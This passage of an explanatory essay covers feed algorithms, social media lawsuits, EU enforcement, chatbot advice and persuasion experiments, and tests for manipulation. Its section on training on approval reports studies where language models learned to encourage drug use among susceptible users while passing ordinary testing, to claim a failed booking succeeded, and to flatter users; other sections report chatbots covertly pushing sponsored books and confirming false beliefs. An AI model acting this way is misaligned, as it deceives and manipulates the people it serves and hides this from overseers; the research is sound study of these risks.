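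*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

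According to the researchers, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was gone. A time-ordered feed would therefore still show them accounts the algorithm had introduced. The same thing may have happened on Facebook, but X is a different platform with different ownership, and the two studies took place three years apart. The experiment also can't show whether anyone at X wanted users to become more conservative, because an algorithm designed only to increase engagement could have had the same effect.

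*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved only those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party were about two points warmer on a 100-point scale if the extension had moved the posts down, and about two points colder if it had moved them up.

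Two points is a small change, but it came from only ten days of reordering. The null result from 2020 is compatible with it, because putting a whole feed in time order changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for instance, people saw less incivility but more political content. Piccardi's experiment shows the short-term effect a platform could have on people if it deliberately promoted or demoted hostility.

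A short trial can easily miss a slow change. Suppose a feed shifts some attitude by 0.01 of a standard deviation each month, and researchers compare two groups of 5,000 people for three months. The true difference would be 0.03 standard deviations, and the standard error of the measured difference would be √(2/5,000) = 0.02. The trial would fail to find a significant effect about two times in three. After five years at the same rate, the shift would reach 0.6 standard deviations, which is more than the difference in anger between the two sets of tweets in Milli's audit.

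The shift might also level off after a month, or people might return to their earlier views, in which case the short trial would have given the right impression. A null result rules out large, fast effects, but it isn't evidence of slow ones. Changing one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged, so she still sees posts her friends wrote in the hope that the algorithm would promote them. An experiment on individuals therefore can't show what would happen if the whole platform changed.

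### The verdict in Los Angeles

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are responsible for the effects of their designs. Kaley, a woman who was 20 by the time of the appeal, sued over harm she said came from using Instagram and YouTube since childhood. In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, a jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

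Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the court repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform".

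The companies deny wrongdoing. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that the companies also point to their parental controls and screen-time tools. Meta's argument about complexity is serious in any individual case, since nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram. The argument about tools is weaker, because people who don't fully recognize their self-control problem won't make full use of them, and a child may recognize it less than an adult.

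Later cases have produced settlements rather than more evidence. According to the Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit*, the next two teenagers' cases chosen for trial were settled or withdrawn, and a school district settled with all the companies it had sued. In August Meta reached settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. In October it also settled with two teenagers whose case was about to be the second to go to trial in Los Angeles. That left Snap, Snapchat's owner, as the only defendant still expected in court, The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reported at the end of the month. About 9,800 injury cases against the four largest social media companies were still pending in November, according to Bloomberg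 figures cited in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

### New Mexico and the free speech objection

In March a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it to treat the harm. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications, under a decree that lasts five years (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta said it would appeal. It had argued that a public nuisance must interfere with a public right, such as access to clean air or water, and that young people in the state also use other companies' platforms.

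In October a different judge in New Mexico imposed a much larger penalty on Meta, $25 billion. That case was about misleading users on matters such as privacy and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), so it has little bearing on whether feeds override people's wishes.

Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Kuhl had treated infinite scroll as a product design that a jury could judge without considering speech. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because making a company pay for past harm is different from telling it how to run its feed, but the judges drew the line between design and speech in different places.

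The free speech objection is that choosing what to show people is an editor's job. If a judge can order a feed to show fewer gripping posts, another judge might order it to show fewer posts that criticise the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that defends its feed as merely giving people what they click on may therefore find it harder to claim that the ranking expresses the company's views.

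Kleinberg's model gives another reason to doubt that courts can separate design from content. It implies that autoplay affects people differently depending on what plays next, just as an automatic refill does more harm with chips than with salad. A jury that sets content aside is therefore judging only part of what kept Kaley on Instagram. This doesn't excuse the companies, since they choose both which videos to recommend and how the next one starts.

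### The European Commission's cases

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own design, including their recommender systems. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do so. Its objections included infinite scroll and autoplay, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". According to Computer Weekly's article *European Commission*, the Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. It considered the existing time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

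In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Hutchinson (2026), in *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, lists infinite scroll and autoplay among the features the Commission cited.

A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November, concerned how its feed ranks videos. The Commission believes that when users watch videos about sadness or body image, the "For You" feed shows them more of the same and can draw them into "rabbit holes" that damage their mental health. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission found that the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. TikTok replied that the Commission had distorted how its platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control", as Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s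 recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports. All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before any final decision. A company found in breach could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The view that people aren't controlled if they can freely refuse assumes that refusing has an effect. If the Commission is right about the "not interested" button, the feed doesn't meet that condition. Pressing the button takes almost no effort, but the software can give more weight to the seconds the person spent watching before she pressed it. A driver who turns off the suggested route changes where the car goes, but a user who tells the feed she doesn't want videos about weight loss may keep getting them because she finds them hard to look away from.

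The Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users explicitly say they want. In Kleinberg's model this makes sense, because viewing time mixes the videos a person wanted with those she watched after she had had enough. But many people never press a button, and viewing time may be the only sign that they enjoyed a long video about birds. A trial could compare a feed that ignores viewing time with one that gives explicit refusals priority over it. (EU law separately requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling.)

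### Negligence and control

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A shop can be negligent for leaving its floor wet, although it doesn't control the customers who slip. The jury in Los Angeles could reach its verdict without deciding whether Kaley could put down her phone, or whether anyone had set a target for her time on it. The verdict also concerned one person, so it doesn't show how strongly the same features affect other users. Settlements show even less, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

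Biedscheid's ruling comes closer to describing control. He wrote that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms is to optimise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Like the city that wanted traffic off the bridge, a company controls its users as a group when it sets a goal for time spent, measures that time and keeps adjusting the feed until users reach the goal, even if each of them can close the app.

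This counts as steering to the extent that people wouldn't have chosen to spend the extra time. *Digital Addiction* offers the best estimate of unwanted use, but it covers only adults in 2020 and doesn't separate the effect of the feed from that of everything else on a phone. The two teenagers who settled with Meta in October say they began using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. A child that young has few settled plans for how to spend her time, so researchers would have trouble defining how much of her use was unwanted.

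## Chatbots that advise: whether people follow, and what the systems learn

A woman who asks a chatbot about a job in another city tells it what she wants, which people rarely do when they open a feed. She gets one answer instead of a list. Unlike a ranking, the answer comes with reasons she can check and argue with. But the reasons also give the developer more ways to influence her, because the model's training affects which facts she reads and in what tone, as well as what it recommends.

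People ask chatbots questions about health, work and relationships that they might otherwise have asked a friend. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys and usage data suggest up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

### A trial of personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then discussed a problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

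The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Giving it personal details about the participant raised the rate at which participants followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling it to be more careful or more concrete made no clear difference.

More than 60% of people given high-stakes advice said they had followed it, about the same share as for trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the risks. But people would also behave this way if the advice was sound whatever the stakes, and in this trial it mostly was. A review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them.

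The 75.6% figure is the rate at which people reported following the advice. It doesn't measure the chatbot's influence, because nobody knows what they would have done without the conversation. Someone the chatbot told to see a doctor about a painful knee may already have been planning to go. Comparison with the hobby group can't show what people would have done, because its members received different advice about different things.

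The advice didn't make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, and two to three weeks later the groups didn't differ. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but the same gap appeared with advice about hobbies, so it may only reflect who was ready to make a change. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and 20 minutes is a short time for help with a career or a marriage.

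### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared skilled people with AI models that were given a side to argue, unlike GPT-4o in the previous trial. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

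The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

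The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

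The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. This weakens the idea that giving people reasons protects them because they can check those reasons. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which leaves about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, eloquence adds nothing to an adviser's power over a perfectly rational listener, but these participants didn't have time to evaluate the claims as such a listener would.

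The AI also outperformed professional canvassers in another experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect on opinions nor anyone's effect on donations was detectable by then. One conversation with a chatbot therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently, but people who use one every day would hear its arguments many more times. The participants had agreed to a long conversation for pay, and the researchers had told the AI what to argue for. The experiments measure what a company or campaign could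 do with a chatbot, just as performative power does for a search engine.

### Sponsored suggestions

Advertisers give companies a commercial reason to use this capacity. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. A company can sell space beside an answer without changing the text, so the presence of advertisements doesn't mean that sponsors influence the answers.

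*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular ebook readers picked a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. For each person, the software randomly chose a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The last column below gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

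| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

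Showing the sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose compared with having the chatbot promote them. About 61% of people chose a sponsored book after persuasion, while 26.8% would have chosen one with neutral descriptions, so at least 34 in every hundred people chose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have picked something else. Because the chatbot had a target, received each reply and could fit its next message to it, this was control in the full sense, although everyone remained free to choose any book.

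The labels barely helped. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, and most people who had read a warning still took a sponsored book. This suggests that disclosure alone is not enough to prevent steering.

People who argue that users remain free to refuse a recommendation can cite the participants' later choices. Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Most did, but those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points, and most of those who had kept their book the first time kept it again. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A real sponsor might pay most to promote a product that few people would choose on its merits.

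Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in the 12 models it tested. This only helps users who suspect a bias, and fewer than one in four people who used a persuasive chatbot without being warned reported noticing any bias.

### What training on approval does

A chatbot can also learn to please people against their interests, even without a sponsor or an instruction to do so. Developers train models partly on approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

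Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training a model on user feedback can teach it to treat susceptible users differently. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Nearly all of them rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in, and the background descriptions of those users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice, so a tester who tried it as an ordinary user would have found nothing wrong.

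In a second setting, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. In a third, it learned to leave out the dangers of a harmful act, because users who went ahead gave higher ratings later. This resembles user tampering. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data sometimes reduced the harm and sometimes made it subtler. These results depend on the simulated ratings. Williams and colleagues call the third setting unrealistic and argue only that a small minority of real users may rate answers in such ways.

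In their therapy setting, the model could recognise the susceptible users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model can't. They used a training environment for empathetic chatbots in which, by default, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied that share and tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Readers of the forum had judged half of the posters at fault.

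Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. Training without validation-seekers left this rate unchanged, but each ten-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by three to four points. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it became more likely to clear both groups.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rise was 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 among those who made no request. When the researchers revealed each user's aim during training, the model behaved much more like the one in the therapy experiment. It cleared at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, at fault or not, and became stricter with others.

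A small calculation shows why hiding the aim matters. Suppose a share s of users rates flattery one point higher than candour, and everyone else rates candour d points higher than flattery. If the model can't tell them apart, flattering everyone earns better ratings than candour when

s > (1 − s)d

If s is 25%, this holds whenever d is less than a third, so the majority's mild preference for candour won't protect them. If s is 2%, d would have to be below about 0.02, so the few who want flattery would rarely change anything. But a model that can recognise the 2% gains by flattering them, however much the others value candour. If this carries over to real products, a chatbot that remembers more about its users might flatter fewer of them but do more harm to those it flatters.

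Standard tests of flattery didn't detect the change that Zhang and colleagues measured. The team also compared six empathetic chatbot models released by other developers with the models they were built from. Five of the six told more at-fault posters who had asked for honesty that they weren't at fault, though the empathetic models also differed from the originals in other ways.

### Flattery in products people use

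In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, treats such withdrawals as evidence that training for short-term approval predictably produces flattery. The episode also shows that a company can notice and reverse the problem, at least when the change is sudden and obvious.

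Ordinary flattery is harder to notice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model were less willing afterwards to repair it than those who talked to a franker one. This may be partly because the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still rated these answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

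This counts against the argument that users will leave an adviser that serves them badly. If people prefer an adviser that makes them worse at settling quarrels, competition will favour it.

Making a chatbot friendlier may make it less accurate. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026) reports research by Lujain Ibrahim, Luc Rocher and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

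### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself (their example is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS). Deferring to an adviser counts only if it leads to one of those three results.

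The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation. The most common serious problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Typically, a user described a suspicion, such as being under surveillance, and Claude confirmed it. Including moderate cases, some form of disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

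Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where harm had actually occurred, conversations in which people had acted against their values got fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which people had come to believe something false got more. A company can therefore use such ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but responses that cause harm users don't recognise may be rated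 highly.

Developers don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. It neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. All these figures come from researchers who were mostly studying their own company's product with the company's own software, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

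### When following is sensible

The woman with the job offer may never have negotiated a salary. If a chatbot tells her that employers usually expect a counter-offer, and she asks for more money, she has used that information for her own purpose. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that persuasion alone isn't manipulation, because people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. It uses "manipulation" only for influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose.

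We also have to compare the advice with what people would otherwise have relied on. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a randomised test of 3,793 adults on four common biases, such as continuing to spend on something that is failing because of the money already spent. AI advice could reduce these biases, depending on the bias and on how the software presented the advice.

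Medicine is a less encouraging case. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people had to work out what might be wrong with a patient and what to do. Rebecca Payne, the doctor who led the trial's medical side, warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous because the chatbot may not recognise when someone needs urgent help.

Trust in advice is justified to the extent that it depends on the advice's quality. Researchers could measure this by asking people to choose something with a calculable cost, such as a phone contract, after stating how much they call and travel. A chatbot would recommend the best contract to one random group and a more expensive one, which pays a commission, to another. A third group would choose without advice. Suppose 80% of people took the good recommendation. If only 30% took the bad one, their trust would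 depend on the quality of the advice. If 75% took it, whoever controlled the chatbot could steer most people to either contract. Half of each advised group could also get links to the prices, to show whether people reject bad advice when they can check it in a minute.

Nobody can calculate whether someone should take a job in another city, but researchers could test how a chatbot influences the decision. They could recruit people facing a similar choice, record their priorities, and have the chatbot argue to half of them that they should move and to the other half that they should stay. If people's priorities still predicted what they decided, the chatbot would have helped them think, but if the side it argued for was a better predictor, it would have made much of the decision for them.

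## Tests that separate advice from steering

A recommendation can greatly change what someone does and still be good advice, as when a doctor persuades a reluctant patient to have a lump examined, so we can't tell whether a system steers people by measuring how much it changes their behavior. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have suggested other ways to tell, which can be grouped into seven tests, though each test gets some cases wrong.

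### Goal: would the recommendation be the same if the provider gained nothing by it?

An engineer can test for steering by removing the provider's gain from the system's objective and checking whether the recommendations change. The test comes from the dispute about GPS. Sunstein defends GPS because it takes drivers where they want to go, while Yeung objects to search rankings that raise the value of the search company's own business.

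In the dentist example, that means setting the operator's penalty on the bridge to zero. Suppose the penalty is two minutes, and the bridge is equally likely to be anything from ten minutes slower to ten minutes faster than the ring road. The penalty changes the recommendation only when the bridge is faster by less than two minutes, which happens on one trip in ten. An auditor who tested only trips where the routes differ by more than two minutes would find nothing wrong.

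Some gains are harmless. For example, a company that sells subscriptions profits from good advice because satisfied users renew. The gains to remove are those that don't depend on the user being better off, such as a commission.

A provider can steer people even when it has nothing to gain. A health ministry's chatbot might talk a woman out of rock climbing, even though she loves it and accepts the risks. The ministry earns nothing from this and would give the same advice whatever its budget, so the chatbot would pass a test based on the provider's gain.

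### Disclosure: does the influence survive the person's learning of it?

A default can still affect people's choices when they are told about it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) found this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, where they asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which medical treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The form had an answer already selected. The researchers told some people about this default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The result bears on Luc Bovens's remark that nudges work best in the dark, which implies that telling people about them should weaken them.

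Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) got a similar result in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a laboratory experiment on contributions to climate protection. A default amount raised contributions. This effect did not change significantly when the researchers told participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both.

People who are told that a default influences them may still keep it, either because they think it is sensible or because they don't want to spend time thinking about it. In the ebook experiment, more than half of the people given a warning and "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book, so the persuasive chatbot would pass a test that only checked whether its influence persisted after disclosure. A better test would also vary the quality of the promoted options, as in the proposed experiment with phone contracts, to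 see whether informed people turn down the poor ones.

The test's result also depends on what people learn. The traffic app that sent a random half of drivers to the highway on clear mornings still works if drivers know its rule, but not if they also know that the highway is clear that morning. In a fair test, people therefore learn the rule and its purpose, but not necessarily every fact the software used.

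### Reasons: does it work through considerations the person can assess?

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they mean influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A secret penalty on the bridge fits this definition, because the driver thinks she is acting on travel times and has no sign that anything else affected the route.

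Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The encyclopedia entry raises this as an objection to the hidden-influence view. Defenders of that view can reply that someone who notices the pressure can take it into account, and that if she gives in, she was either coerced or acted on a bad reason, rather than manipulated. This reply preserves the definition, but it implies that an app isn't manipulative if it openly begs a user to stay every time she tries to close it.

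Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, has a rival account, on which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. He defended it in a 2025 book and discusses it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026). The mistake may be a false belief, excessive guilt, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Open pressure can also count as manipulation when it gets a person to act against her own better judgement.

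Attention matters for recommender systems because a ranking works largely by directing it. If a search engine puts a weak page about the woman's drug at the top, she may give that page more weight than it deserves without forming any false belief.

Philosophers with views like Noggle's disagree about how to determine what counts as a mistake. Noggle's early work asked whether the influencer considered the belief or emotion faulty, while others ask whether it really is faulty. The second test is easier to apply to software that learned its behaviour from clicks, since the software may have no opinion about which fears are excessive. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* also starts from the person affected, and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. On that view, the feed that showed outrage for ten rounds could be manipulative even though nobody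 planned it.

An experiment could apply the reasons test to a chatbot. One randomly assigned group would get the chatbot's full answer about a job offer, and another would get the same facts as a plain list, without the warmth or urgency. If both groups made the recommended choice equally often, the facts probably influenced them more than the tone did.

But a chatbot could still pass the test while giving five true reasons to take the job and leaving out three against it. Ordinary route advice would fail a strict version of the test, because a driver can't check the traffic on roads she isn't using. It seems enough that someone she could turn to, such as an independent reviewer, can check the advice.

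### Refusal: what does it cost to decline or leave?

Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from a 1986 book by Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could still have refused, but the doctor had made refusing harder.

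One way to test for steering is to count only the burdens that the adviser adds. A driver who ignores a warning about a closed bridge may lose an hour, but the app didn't cause that delay. If she has to dismiss the same suggestion six times, or loses her saved places when she deletes the app, the operator is responsible. A tester can count the taps, prompts and minutes needed to accept suggestions over a whole session and compare them with those needed to decline.

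The ebook experiment is again a difficult case, because any shopper could have asked for a different book in one short message, yet the persuasive chatbot changed what at least a third of them chose. Making a recommendation easy to refuse rules out only one way of steering people.

### Endorsement: would the person approve the change in themselves?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is acting on a desire she rejects. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) applies the distinction to social media and argues that feeds rely on behaviour and so frustrate second-order desires.

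Brown imagines someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught his eye although he has no preference between the two kinds of video. He may think it was a waste of time and prefer videos like the one he skipped, or some third kind. His spouse may have been talking to him, or he may have hated the video and watched it anyway. The software records the same twelve seconds in every case.

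So the test requires asking people whether they approve of how they have changed. The definition of user tampering covers both a music app that teaches someone to like difficult jazz and a feed that makes her fond of outrage. Her answers could separate the two cases, since she might be glad of the first change but ashamed of the second.

Whether people approve of a recommendation's influence can depend on when researchers ask them. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. Nobody could usefully have asked her beforehand whether she approved of where the recommendations would lead. Asking only afterwards is also a problem, because the system may have shaped the person who answers. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and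 Autonomy*, note that theories based on endorsement have trouble with manipulation and addiction, because a person may fully identify with a desire whatever its origin.

Other theories focus on whether a person can recognise and respond to good reasons. Suppose a feed draws someone into an extreme diet. She may sincerely approve of her new tastes and still dismiss clear evidence that the diet is making her ill. Asking how she responds to that evidence would reveal a problem that we would miss if we asked only whether she approves of her tastes.

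Approval can also rest on a misunderstanding. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman called Farah sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The software chose them because of her neighbourhood, but she concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to correct this. Brown recommends telling users which similarities their feeds rely on, though he accepts that complex models are hard to explain and that many users ignore the controls they already have.

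Failing this test doesn't prove that a person has lost the ability to govern her own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be fully autonomous and still fall for manipulation, so researchers need separate evidence to show a loss of autonomy.

### Baseline: how far do preferences move from where they would have gone?

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that designers could run before launching a system. The designers would train a model on past behaviour to predict how the system would change its users' preferences, then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful. A large difference would be a reason to investigate.

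The measure is

distance = Σ E[vₜ(xₜ) − sₜ(xₜ)]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses in round t. It is worth vₜ(xₜ) to her given the preferences she has developed under the new system, and would be worth sₜ(xₜ) if her preferences had followed the safe path. E is the expected value, and Σ sums over the rounds.

Carroll and his co-authors suggest comparing a user's preferences with two baselines. One is her initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. They call the changes in this second case natural shifts. Ideally, they would compare her with someone who could see and consider everything available, but no such person exists.

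The choice of baseline can change the result. In the calm and outrage example, ten rounds of outrage get 8.0 expected clicks. If clicks stand for value, the same items would have been worth 5.0 to the user with her initial preferences, a distance of 3.0. If the baseline is instead a random feed that shows outrage half the time, the distance falls to 0.9, because that feed would also make her fonder of outrage and the ten items would be worth about 7.1 to her. The recommender changes her preferences by the same amount in both comparisons, but it looks much safer in the second.

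Using people's initial preferences as the baseline has the opposite fault, because every change then counts as suspect. A system that minimised the distance from that baseline would try to keep people as they are.

In simulations, Carroll and colleagues trained one system to maximise long-run engagement and another to maximise short-run engagement. The long-run system scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-run system. But its recommendations scored only −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, compared with 1.99 for the short-run system. Adding both baselines to the long-run system's objective raised this second score to 6.21 and cut engagement to 5.28, a loss of about 30%. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing users increased engagement. Their results show that such a penalty can work, but not how much real feeds change people or what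 the penalty would cost a real company.

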